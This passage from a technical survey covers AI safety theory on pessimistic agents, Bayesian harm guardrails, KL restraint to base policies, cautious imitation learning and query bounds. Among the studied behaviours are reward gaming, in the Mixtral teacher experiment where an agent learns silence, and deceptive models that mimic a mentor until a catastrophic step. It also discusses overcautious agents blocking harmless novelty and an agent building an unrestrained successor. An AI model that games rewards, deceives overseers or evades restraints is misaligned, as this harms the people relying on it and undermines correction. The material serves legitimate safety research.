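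1 − (1 − β) / (*c*ᴇ *w*(μ))

Here μ is the true world-model, *w*(μ) is its prior probability, and *c*ᴇ is a number that tends to be smaller for more complex events. If *E* ever does happen, the mentor will probably have chosen the action that caused it. The proof relies on a gloomy copy of the truth:

1. The copy makes the same predictions as μ until *E* happens, and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. The agent's full set of world-models contains this copy, because checking for *E* adds little to the computation. The number *c*ᴇ is the copy's prior probability divided by that of μ.
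2. Until *E* happens, no evidence can favour one over the other. The copy's posterior probability therefore stays at exactly *c*ᴇ times that of μ.
3. Misleading evidence can lower the posterior probability of μ, but the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100. The same holds for any other fraction.
4. As long as the copy's posterior probability is above 1 − β, the copy is in the candidate set. Without it, the models in the set couldn't add up to β.
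5. Any policy that would cause *E* now has a pessimistic value of zero. If another policy has a positive value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent asks the mentor.

This requires β to be very close to 1. Suppose *c*ᴇ is 0.001 and *w*(μ) is 0.01, so the copy starts with a probability of 0.00001. For 99% safety, β must be at least 0.9999999. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

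The proof depends on chance only through the posterior probability of μ, so the same 99% covers all events with a *c*ᴇ of at least 0.001 at once. If each extra bit in a program halves its prior probability, a *c*ᴇ of 0.001 allows about ten bits for describing the event, and few events are that simple. An event that takes 100 bits to describe would require a 1 − β of around 10⁻³⁴.

Cohen and Hutter reply that *w*(μ) is less of a problem than it looks, because the mentor could choose the first several thousand actions and the resulting posterior could serve as the agent's new prior. In the example, this could raise *w*(μ) from 0.01 to nearly 1 and make the required 1 − β about a hundred times larger. But it can't raise *c*ᴇ, because safe experience never distinguishes the true environment from its gloomy copy.

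The theorem holds as long as the mentor never causes a disaster, even if the mentor wouldn't recognize one. A person who watches the agent and vetoes bad actions has a harder job, because they may not notice that a long and unfamiliar series of steps is leading to disaster.

Once rewards have continued after an event, the pessimistic copy is ruled out, so the agent may cause the event again. Delayed harm also needs its own description, such as "this action will probably start a fire next week". A program must be able to check that condition before the fire starts, and this check may be far more complex than checking for a fire.

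### An agent that departs from its mentor

Even an extremely pessimistic agent can behave differently from its mentor. Cohen and Hutter show this with a mentor who tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between heads and tails. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. The agent learns this and, in the long run, picks heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β, while a pure imitator would keep choosing at random.

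If the mentor made every choice, an observer who suspects a slight bias towards heads would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% sure that the coin was unfair. With the pessimistic agent, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually.

But the observer becoming 99% sure is an unprecedented event, which the agent should avoid causing. The two theorems are compatible because the mentor can make the toss that finally convinces the observer, after the agent has tipped the count towards heads. Together they imply that, with β close enough to 1, the convincing toss probably does come from the mentor. The safety guarantee therefore depends on how the mentor behaves in situations the agent has created, which may be unlike any the mentor would reach alone.

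### What the guarantees cost

Nobody can run this agent as defined except with a very simple set of world-models. The algorithm in the paper's appendix plans by going through every possible future up to a fixed length. If rewards lose 1% of their weight per step and the algorithm has to be accurate to 0.01, that length is 459 steps. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ futures. Cohen and Hutter accept that the agent is intractable and expect better approximations of Bayesian reasoning to help, perhaps without losing the guarantees.

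The theorems also assume realizability. Cohen and Hutter argue that the set of all computable world-models is large enough to make this assumption harmless. But using such a large set makes the computing problem worse, because the agent can't calculate exact probabilities over it. A designer who uses a smaller set to make the agent practical has to defend the assumption again and make sure the set contains the gloomy copies.

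Cohen and Hutter would have liked finite bounds, but the only ones they knew of for agents in such general environments were on how well an agent predicts the results of its own behaviour. A general bound on regret is impossible because of traps like the one in Kosoy's example.

Pessimism also stops the agent from doing harmless new things. The theorem applies to any first event, whether a cure or a catastrophe, and the agent has to wait for the mentor to set the precedent. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their own agent can be less pessimistic because β controls how many models it considers.

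They argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should still outperform many people, because it can exploit any pattern that its observations make more than 99% certain, and people often overlook such patterns. However, the safety example above needed β = 0.9999999. An agent that pessimistic may ignore any pattern that is less than 99.99999% certain, so the argument for its usefulness is much weaker.

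### A simpler agent with a known learning rate

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution without searching for the worst model. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a large negative reward, −*L*. The agent maximizes its average value over all world-models and hands control to a mentor whenever the value of its best policy falls to −1 or below. After a long run of high rewards, the agent is cautious about anything new because it has little to gain and could lose a great deal.

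If *L* = 999 and the agent gives a probability *p* to receiving −999 forever, its value is at most 1 − 1,000*p*, so it hands over control once *p* reaches 0.2%. It also lets a mentor explore for periods that start at random. The probability that one starts at step *t* is *t* to the power −1/3, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

In the first *T* steps, the number of steps where this agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows no faster than about *T* to the power 2/3. The 2020 agent had no such rate. The expected number of times the agent hands over control for safety, rather than for exploration, is finite over its whole lifetime.

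The safety result is also stronger, because it has no probability of failure and doesn't depend on the prior probability of the true world-model. If the shortest program that recognizes an event has *K* bits, the agent's own policy never causes the event first as long as *L* is at least 2 to the power *K* + *C*, where *C* is a constant. Each extra bit in *K* doubles both the *L* that the designer needs and the limit on safety handovers.

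The new agent isn't computable either, and Ebtekar and Cohen give no experiments. They acknowledge that the agent blocks harmless novelty, including any achievement beyond all of its mentors. They also warn that it might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop that successor.

### Rejecting actions that a plausible theory calls harmful

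A designer can also apply pessimism only to harm and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail that rejects any proposed action whose risk of harm is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote may go against that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct one.

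Suppose four theories have the same posterior probabilities as the world-models in the table above, and they put the chance that an action causes harm at 1%, 2%, 30% and 90%. The weighted average is 5.4%, so a guardrail that limits the average to 10% allows the action. A cautious guardrail instead uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory. It counts a theory as plausible if the theory's posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. With α = 0.05, it keeps the first three theories, whose highest estimate is 30%, and rejects the action.

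Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate in the set is at least the true risk at every step if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. This holds even if the source of the data changes over time.

If the data are independent examples from one fixed source, a simpler rule eventually works. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its estimate of harm, then uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable. Any theory with a larger product than the true theory must then have a higher estimate of harm, so the guardrail doesn't underestimate the risk. The proof doesn't show how much data is enough.

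They tested these rules on a simulated device with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward depends on how many of them match a hidden list. The device explodes if a reward is too high, which represents a conflict between profit and safety. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected a lever and the device often exploded. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every lever and the agent earned little. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages over the theories.

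The guarantee applies only at the overcautious end of this range. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

Small risks add up over an episode, as they do in a robot task with several steps. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk of harm per action. Twenty-five actions in a row, each with a 10% risk, lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

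Later proposals use the guardrail as one part of a larger system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes checking other AI systems with a "Scientist AI", which predicts what will happen and has no goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another system's output violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the output if the probability was too high.

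*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version, in which the system compares the predicted odds of harm with and without releasing an answer. If releasing the answer raises the odds too much, the system withholds it and can switch to a safe fallback. This check uses one prediction averaged over theories and doesn't search for the most worrying plausible theory. The paper's safety argument concerns a predictor that develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, which the cautious set of theories guards against.

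### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models often restrain an agent by keeping it close to a *base policy* that predicts what people would do. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to the agent's actions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that this restraint can fail in new situations if the base policy is a Bayesian imitation of people and not the people themselves:

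1. Something simple happens for the first time.
2. The imitator has never seen how people act after this event, so it has to give some probability to many simple patterns of behaviour, including ones that no person would follow.
3. The agent adopts the pattern that earns the most reward. If the imitator gives that pattern a probability of 1 in 1,000, the total divergence is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however long the agent continues.

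More training data helps very little, because simple things keep happening for the first time.

They tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral, which played both a student and the base policy for a teacher. The agent played the teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. When the agent could diverge from the base policy by a total of 20 per conversation, it learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. With a limit of 10, it moved toward the same behavior with moderate success.

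A limit of 10 corresponds to behaviour that appears in about 1 in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student with silence. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the agent's in 85% of comparisons at the limit of 10 and 89% at 20. Silence is simple whether or not it earns a high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing policies tend to be simple.

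Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns it, and gives the remaining probability to asking for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an agent diverges from this policy at least as much as it diverges from the person. Any finite limit on divergence from the policy then rules out every action the person would never take. They could not test this, because nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator.

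## Imitators that act only as far as their models of the mentor agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) introduced the pessimistic base policy from the end of the previous section as a standalone agent that only copies a mentor. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it pursues no reward, and its candidates are models of how the mentor acts.

Earlier theory of imitation learning covered only environments that restart, where mistakes don't carry over into the next attempt. This imitator's environment never restarts, so it has to behave safely before it knows the mentor well.

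### Acting with the lowest probability

At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the mentor by posterior probability and keeps the top ones.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. If the models disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the mentor, who chooses the action.
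5. If the mentor chose, it updates its posterior. It doesn't update after its own actions, because they contain no evidence about the mentor.

The table shows one step with two models and two actions.

| | Action A | Action B | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Imitator | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If both models gave A and B a probability of 0.5, the imitator would choose between them at random and never ask. It couldn't predict the mentor's next choice, but another answer from the mentor wouldn't improve its estimate of the odds. If each model were certain of one action, the imitator would act when they agreed and ask when they didn't, as in the simplest algorithm.

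If model 1 is right, the mentor's answers raise the total probability of B to 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39, which is 1.3 times the mentor's own 0.3. In general, if the models the imitator keeps include the right one, it takes an action without asking with at most the mentor's probability. Asking adds θ times the mentor's probability, where θ is the probability of asking. The action's total probability is therefore at most (1 + θ) times the mentor's.

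The imitator keeps a *top set* of models, chosen by the same test as the plausible theories in Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. Each model's posterior must be at least α times the combined posterior of that model and all those ranked above it. With posteriors of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, the ratios are 1, 0.33, 0.09 and 0.01, so an α of 0.2 keeps two models and an α of 0.05 keeps three. A smaller α leads to closer imitation but more questions.

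### What the theorems guarantee

All the theorems assume realizability. Write *w* for the prior probability of the mentor's true policy.

The right model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w* because, as in Cohen and Hutter's proof, its posterior is unlikely ever to fall from *w* to below α. If *w* is 0.1 and the designer wants this bound to be 99%, α has to be 0.001. In practice the designer has to guess *w*, and Cohen and colleagues can offer no general advice on how to do so.

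A second theorem limits the questions. If there are |*A*| possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole lifetime is at most

|*A*| α⁻³ (24/*w* + 12)

The cube arises because the imitator sees the mentor's choice only when it asks. If it saw every choice, wrong models would keep losing posterior probability, and the sum of squared disagreements within the top set would be finite. But it asks with probability θ, so each squared disagreement is multiplied by θ. The disagreement is itself θ, so each term in the sum is θ³.

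The sum is finite, so the query rate must approach zero. As with the pessimistic agent, this doesn't limit the total number of questions. If θ at step *t* were *t* to the power −0.4, the cubes would add up to about 5.6, but the imitator would still ask about 6,600 questions in its first million steps.

The remaining theorems compare what happens under the imitator with what would have happened under the mentor. While the right model is in the top set, the imitator's unassisted probabilities fall short of the mentor's by a total of exactly θ, so they converge to the mentor's as the probability of asking goes to zero. The KL divergence between the two courses of events grows no faster than *t* to the power 2/3, so the average per step goes to zero. These comparisons of events also require that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to who chose an action.

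The last theorem is about rare events. If an event would have probability *p* under the mentor, the upper limit on its probability under the imitator goes to zero as *p* does. The limit is weak because it gets worse with time, as the factors of 1 + θ multiply from step to step, and improves only with the cube of the logarithm of 1/*p*. With two actions, *w* = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the limit is below 100% only if *p* is less than about 1 in 10 to the power 346,000.

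Two stronger results follow directly from the rule of taking the lowest probability. If the mentor would never take an action, one model in the top set gives it a probability of zero, so the imitator never takes it either, except with a probability of at most α/*w* over the whole lifetime, or 1% in this example. Since θ can't exceed 1, the imitator also at most doubles the probability of any action at a single step. If the mentor makes a slip once in a million steps, the imitator's probability of making it in the same situation is at most two in a million. The theory does not tightly limit how small differences over many steps might lead the imitator into situations that the mentor would rarely reach.

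### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a small simulated problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies whether the restaurant should have each of four features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes, and a photogenic setting. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The twelve unknown probabilities have three possible values each, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 models. A client leaves if the recommendations no longer fit the right probabilities, and leaves at once if a feature they always want is missing.

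In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator with α = 10⁻¹⁴ asked an average of 487 questions (plus or minus 53), and no client left. It asked in 1.5% of all steps, but a client needs a recommendation in only three-eighths of them. In the rest, all the models agree that there is nothing to do, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of the real decisions.

For example, after 1,000 steps in one run, the models in the top set assigned probabilities ranging from 11% to 44% to one recommendation for the second client. The imitator cautiously used the lowest of these, so it made that recommendation unassisted with a probability of only 11%.

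If all the models start out equally likely, the limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this problem. The sum can't exceed 32,768 over 32,768 steps even if the imitator asks every time, so this limit gives no information about the run. The theorem about the top set is much more useful, because by that theorem the chance of ever dropping the right model is about 5 in a billion. As long as that model stays in the set, the imitator never leaves out a feature that a client always wants.

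### Why the limit and the run are so far apart

A rough calculation explains the 487 questions. Suppose the agent says yes to a feature with probability 2/3, and the imitator has to rule out 1/3. Each yes doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each no halves them, so on average the odds double once every three answers. At α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator drops the wrong value when the odds reach about 10¹⁴ to 1, which takes about 46.5 doublings, or 140 answers. That makes 420 answers for three clients. The true figure is somewhat higher because the imitator keeps asking about each client until it has settled the slowest of the four features.

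By this calculation, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1/α, while the theorem's limit grows with the cube of 1/α. Much of the gap therefore comes from the theorem's generality, because it has to hold for every set of models with the same *w*. Some of it may also come from the proof, which Cohen and colleagues describe as circuitous. They don't know whether a better rate is possible.

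The query rate doesn't stay low for harder sets of models, though. In the travel agency, each answer gives evidence about all four features for that client, and the wrong models aren't deceptive. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case without these advantages. There are *N* models and *N* decisions, and at each decision one model disagrees with all the others. That model is wrong at every decision except one, where it is correct and the rest recommend a catastrophic action. The imitator can't identify that decision without asking, so it has to ask about nearly every decision.

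Cohen agreed that no general guarantee can beat this and that the proved limit is worse, but thought the case unrealistic. If the mentor's first action is to write a paragraph, at least half of the wrong models will probably have predicted a different one, so a single observation eliminates all of those models. As long as that continues, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/*w*. Christiano replied that the safety case then rests mainly on this informal argument, which would need its own theorem. The worry is about models that ordinary observations never rule out, because they predict the mentor perfectly until a moment when a wrong prediction would do great harm.

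In the same discussion, Kosoy sketched a rule that needs fewer questions, for a mentor who never acts at random and has two possible actions. It assumes that harmful models have a total prior probability of at most ε and that the right model has a prior probability of at least δ. The imitator acts alone if the models predicting one action outweigh the others by more than ε, because harmful models are then too improbable to have determined the result. It also acts alone if all surviving models predict the same action. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is then roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.01%, that is about 100, compared with 10,000 in Christiano's case. Christiano accepted the argument for such mentors but saw a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

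### Ensembles and learned error estimates

Nobody can keep an exact posterior over realistic models of a person. A natural substitute is an *ensemble*, a handful of neural networks trained separately on the mentor's choices. In their 2024 paper on keeping agents close to a trusted policy, Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step forward. But because the networks may share an error, they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities.

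Robotics researchers had already been using simpler triggers for several years. Most of these triggers build on DAgger, a 2011 method in which the learner acts, the mentor supplies the right action for the situations the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on the new data. Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho's *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which adds a second network to predict whether the learner is about to deviate from what the mentor would do. If so, the mentor takes over. SafeDAgger relies on this single estimate of error and does not compare candidates.

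Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, argued that a single limit on how far the learner may depart from the mentor's action is too strict far from danger and too loose close to it. They trained ten networks and used the variance of the networks' proposed actions as a measure of doubt. The learner acts only if the variance is below one threshold and the average proposed action is within another threshold of the mentor's. *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes that this rule requires the mentor to supply an action at every step. EnsembleDAgger made training safer but didn't aim to save the mentor's time.

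Variance among proposed actions also differs from disagreement about probabilities. Suppose a mentor passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. Ten networks trained to minimize squared error may all learn the average action, which is to drive straight at the obstacle. The variance among their proposed actions is close to zero, so the doubt rule lets the learner act. Menda and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor mostly has one preferred action in each situation. The minimum-probability imitator doesn't need this assumption, because its models can represent both choices.

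In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a familiar situation, such as fitting a ring over a peg, can still be difficult. Their robot asks for help if its ensemble disagrees or if its learned estimate of the risk of failing the task exceeds a threshold. They tested both triggers in a simulation of the ring task. The last column counts the mentor's actions in each successful attempt with help.

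| Trigger | Success alone, after training | Success with help | Mentor's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 19.5 |
| Ensemble disagreement only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 9.8 |
| Estimated risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 2.5 |
| Both | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 21.3 |

Asking for help only when its models disagreed caught most of the robot's failures, with half as much help as SafeDAgger. The robot that used both disagreement and estimated risk did best, but it also received the most demonstrations in training, at 43.6 mentor actions per successful attempt. The extra data can't fully explain its advantage, because the robot that used only estimated risk received 35.1 and did no better on its own than the one that used only disagreement, which received 7.8.

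ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds for disagreement and risk from a budget. If the user allows requests at 1% of steps, each threshold is set so that 1% of the situations the robot has already met exceed it. In the test, the robot switched to the mentor at 1.15% of steps because of disagreement and at 0.79% because of risk, about twice the budget in total. Unlike α, which fixes the level of safety and leaves the number of questions open, a budget fixes only how often the robot asks.

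### What recent tests of these triggers found

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) compared both ensemble methods with their own method, AIM, a trigger that learns when a mentor would step in. AIM trains a network to give a high score to any action that differs from what the mentor did in the same situation. It also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so the agent can ask before it makes a mistake. Each method could use the mentor for up to 2,000 steps. The table shows how often the agent succeeded alone afterwards and the share of training steps the mentor controlled.

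| Method | Driving, success | Driving, mentor's share | Grid maze, success | Grid maze, mentor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 55% | 38% | 36% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 21% | 42% | 27% |
| AIM | 82% | 24% | 63% | 9% |
| The mentor itself | 84% | | 78% | |

In the driving test, AIM and ThriftyDAgger relied on the mentor about equally, so AIM's 24-point lead came from asking at more useful moments. Two recorded moments show how variance can be a poor signal for when to ask. In one, the car in front turned sharply and the mentor would have intervened, but the networks agreed, so the agent didn't ask. In the other, the agent could already handle a curve, but it asked because the variance was still above the threshold. On a straight road with a few obstacles, ThriftyDAgger kept asking throughout, while AIM asked only near the obstacles.

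The mentors in these tests were trained neural networks, and Cai and colleagues assume that the mentor always acts correctly. The success rates measure how much the agent learned from its questions, not how many dangerous actions a trigger would stop in use. Cai and colleagues came closer to measuring that when they compared the agents' actions with the mentor's in situations that called for hard braking or a sharp turn. The AIM agent departed from the mentor less often throughout training than the agents using either ensemble method.

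The method based on disagreeing policy copies in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* was also EnsembleDAgger, and it needed more human control than either alternative. Together with Cai and colleagues' results, this suggests that variance among proposed actions is a poor guide to when a robot needs help, since it can be high when every action would work and low when every action would fail.

Other recent work also trains a separate predictor instead of relying on raw uncertainty. *INSIGHT* (2025) does this for models that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. It feeds several measures of the model's uncertainty at each step into a small network, which learns from labelled examples when the robot should ask. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) found that learned scores separated failed attempts from successful ones better than scores computed afterwards from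 an already trained policy. The latter scores marked most attempts as successes. But a trained predictor can be wrong too. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that ThriftyDAgger's effectiveness depends on how accurately it estimates both novelty and risk. Neither estimate has a limit on its error like the α/*w* of the minimum-probability imitator.

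## How many questions safety requires

With *N* candidate objectives, the simplest algorithm asks at most *N* − 1 questions. That limit doesn't help when a rule depends on a quantity such as weight or temperature, because there are infinitely many candidates. In that case, the number of questions depends largely on how situations arise.

Suppose a kitchen robot may heat a bowl of soup unless the bowl is too full. The fill level runs from 0 to 1, and each candidate objective is a cut-off below which the robot should heat the bowl and above which it should refuse. If the mentor has approved a bowl at 0.50 and refused one at 0.70, the true cut-off could be anywhere between them. The robot has to ask about a bowl at 0.60, but not about one at 0.40 or 0.80. Cohn and colleagues' region of uncertainty, which later work calls the *region of disagreement*, runs from 0.50 to 0.70.

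If fill levels arrive at random, with every level equally likely, this region shrinks quickly. A new bowl falls inside the region only if its fill level is closer to the true cut-off than that of every earlier bowl on the same side. The tenth bowl on one side has a 1 in 10 chance of being the closest so far, and the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance. After *t* bowls, the region is about 2/*t* wide on average, so the robot asks about 2 ln *T* questions in *T* steps. In a million steps, it asks about 28 questions and never takes a wrong action unassisted.

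An adversary can force a question at every step by always filling the bowl to the middle of the region. Each answer halves the region but never empties it. The robot still makes no mistakes, but its need to ask never decreases.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) uses cut-offs to show the difference between two measures of a candidate set. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of situations for which the candidates give every possible combination of answers. For cut-offs it is 1, because no cut-off refuses a bowl at 0.3 and heats one at 0.6. The VC dimension determines how hard it is to learn from random situations. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that has to guess every time, and for cut-offs it is infinite.

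### What a few mistakes would save

Even one permitted mistake greatly reduces the number of questions. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates and an adversary picks the situations. An agent that may never be wrong could need 1,023 questions. An agent that may be wrong once can use this rule:

1. If at least 32 candidates support each of the two possible actions, it asks. Either answer eliminates at least 32 candidates, so this happens at most 32 times.
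2. If fewer than 32 candidates support one of the actions, it takes the other one. If that turns out to be wrong, fewer than 32 candidates remain, and from then on it asks whenever they disagree.

The total is at most about 64 questions. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) cites the general form of this result, in which permitting *k* mistakes reduces the limit to (*k* + 1) × *N*^(1/(*k* + 1)). Permitting two mistakes would reduce it to about 30 questions. Accepting more mistakes to ask fewer questions is reasonable if a mistake means lukewarm soup, but not if it means a fire. The agent also has to find out when it has made a mistake.

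Goel and colleagues study a case between purely random and purely hostile situations. Situations arrive at random, but an adversary can insert as many others as it likes. The learner may abstain at any step and is penalized for abstaining only in the random situations, but it isn't told which those are.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) give the best known limits in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. When the VC dimension is 1, a learner that knows how ordinary situations are distributed can make at most 48 mistakes in a million steps, while abstaining in only two ordinary situations on average. It guesses when a wrong guess would rule out many candidates, so it depends on mistakes for much of its learning.

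If the learner doesn't know the distribution and the adversary fixes its insertions in advance, the learner can choose any α from 0 up to 1. Over *T* steps, it then makes about *T* to the power α mistakes and abstains in about *d* times *T* to the power 1 − α ordinary situations, where *d* is the VC dimension. With α = 1/2 and *d* = 1, that is about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 such abstentions in a million steps, ignoring constants.

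Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no learner can do fundamentally better on every candidate set. With α = 0, their result means that for some sets, including some with a VC dimension of only 1, a learner must abstain in a fixed share of ordinary situations to keep its expected number of mistakes close to zero. This holds even if the learner sees the right answer after every step. An agent that sees only the answers to its own questions has less to learn from, so it faces the same limit.

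### The disagreement coefficient

For random situations without insertions, Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, measures how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks. Take the true candidate *h\** and every candidate that differs from it in at most a share *r* of situations. Then find the share of situations in which any two of these candidates disagree, and divide it by *r*. The *disagreement coefficient*, θ, is the largest value this ratio takes for any *r*:

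θ = sup over *r* > 0 of P(DIS(B(*h\**, *r*))) / *r*

Here B(*h\**, *r*) is the group of candidates near the true one, and DIS is their region of disagreement. When the candidates are cut-offs and every fill level is equally likely, the nearby candidates lie within *r* of the true cut-off on either side. Their region of disagreement is 2*r* wide, so θ is 2.

The coefficient can be much larger for a rule that is only slightly more complicated. Suppose the robot may heat a bowl only if its fill level lies between two limits. Then θ is the larger of 4 and 1 divided by the width of the permitted range. For a range 0.01 wide, θ is 100. Until the mentor approves a bowl, the permitted range could be a very narrow interval anywhere on the scale, so the robot must ask about every new level. In this example, it asks 100 questions on average before it finds a permitted level.

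For rules that compare a weighted sum of *n* features with zero, Hanneke gives a coefficient between (π/4)√*n* and π√*n* if situations are spread evenly over all directions. With 100 features, the coefficient is between about 8 and 31.

The coefficient leads to a limit on questions because the region keeps halving. Write *P* for the probability that a new situation falls in the region of disagreement. The proof has three steps:

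1. The learner asks about random situations in the region until every remaining candidate is wrong in at most a share 1/(2θ) of it. This takes roughly θ*d* questions, ignoring logarithmic factors.
2. Outside the region, all the candidates are right. Each one therefore differs from the truth in at most a share *P*/(2θ) of all situations.
3. By the definition of θ, candidates that close to the truth can disagree in at most θ × *P*/(2θ) = *P*/2 of situations.

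Reducing *P* to ε therefore takes roughly θ*d* log(1/ε) questions. For an agent at work, *P* is the probability that it will need to ask at the next step. An *active learner*, which chooses which examples to have labelled, can stop once *P* reaches ε and accept a small error rate, but an agent that must never be wrong has to keep asking whenever a step falls in what remains of the region.

The constants in Hanneke's proof are so large that, for cut-offs, the bound is about 5,100 questions to bring *P* down to one in a million with 95% confidence, while the direct calculation gives about 29. The bound is useful mainly for comparing candidate sets and for showing that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

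It also tolerates limited changes in the mix of situations. If no kind of situation becomes more than twice or less than half as common, θ can rise at most fourfold. An adversary who brings only half-decided bowls changes the mix much more, because situations that used to be rare then make up all of it.

### What noisy answers do to the count

If no candidate fits the mentor's answers perfectly, the learner may ask many more questions. In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* by Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), the learner asks up to about 2θν*T* questions in *T* steps, plus terms that grow more slowly, where ν is the share of situations in which the best candidate differs from the answers. For cut-offs with ν = 1%, this is 40,000 questions in a million steps, compared with 28 when one candidate fits the answers perfectly.

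In the worst case, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to ν*T* for the learner to be as accurate as one that sees every answer. The query rate therefore levels off instead of going to zero.

The simplest algorithm also fails when answers are noisy, because one wrong answer can permanently remove the best candidate. Hanneke describes learners that remove a candidate only when they have strong statistical evidence that another is better. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a learner that keeps every candidate. At each step, it finds the candidate with the lowest error rate so far and the best candidate among those that give the opposite answer. It asks if the two have similar error rates, and otherwise asks with a probability that falls as the gap grows.

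These methods also provide a weaker guarantee. The learner's final rule is nearly as accurate as the best candidate, but the learner may take wrong actions along the way. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* later removed the disagreement coefficient from the leading term of the query count under noise, and showed that choosing which labels to request reduces this term for every candidate set. This result concerns the accuracy of the final rule, so it doesn't restore the guarantee of no mistakes.

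### Why a small query rate can't protect against every mentor

The limits so far assume a restricted set of candidates. Plaut and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, in the worst case, an agent whose query rate goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

In the model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through all *T* steps. The agent never observes these probabilities, and it learns what the mentor would do only by asking. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through minus the agent's. By the theorem, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1 if the number of queries grows more slowly than *T*. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to fail to avoid catastrophe even though the mentor is certain to avoid it.

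This happens even though Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action from a nearby situation is almost as safe as the mentor's action for the present one. The difference in safety is at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, for some constant *L*.

The proof constructs a world that satisfies this assumption but in which experience is of little use elsewhere:

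1. It divides a line of situations from 0 to 1 into *f* equal sections, and tosses a coin for each section to decide which of two actions is safe there.
2. The safe action never causes a catastrophe. The other action carries no risk at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to *L*/(2*f*) at the midpoint.
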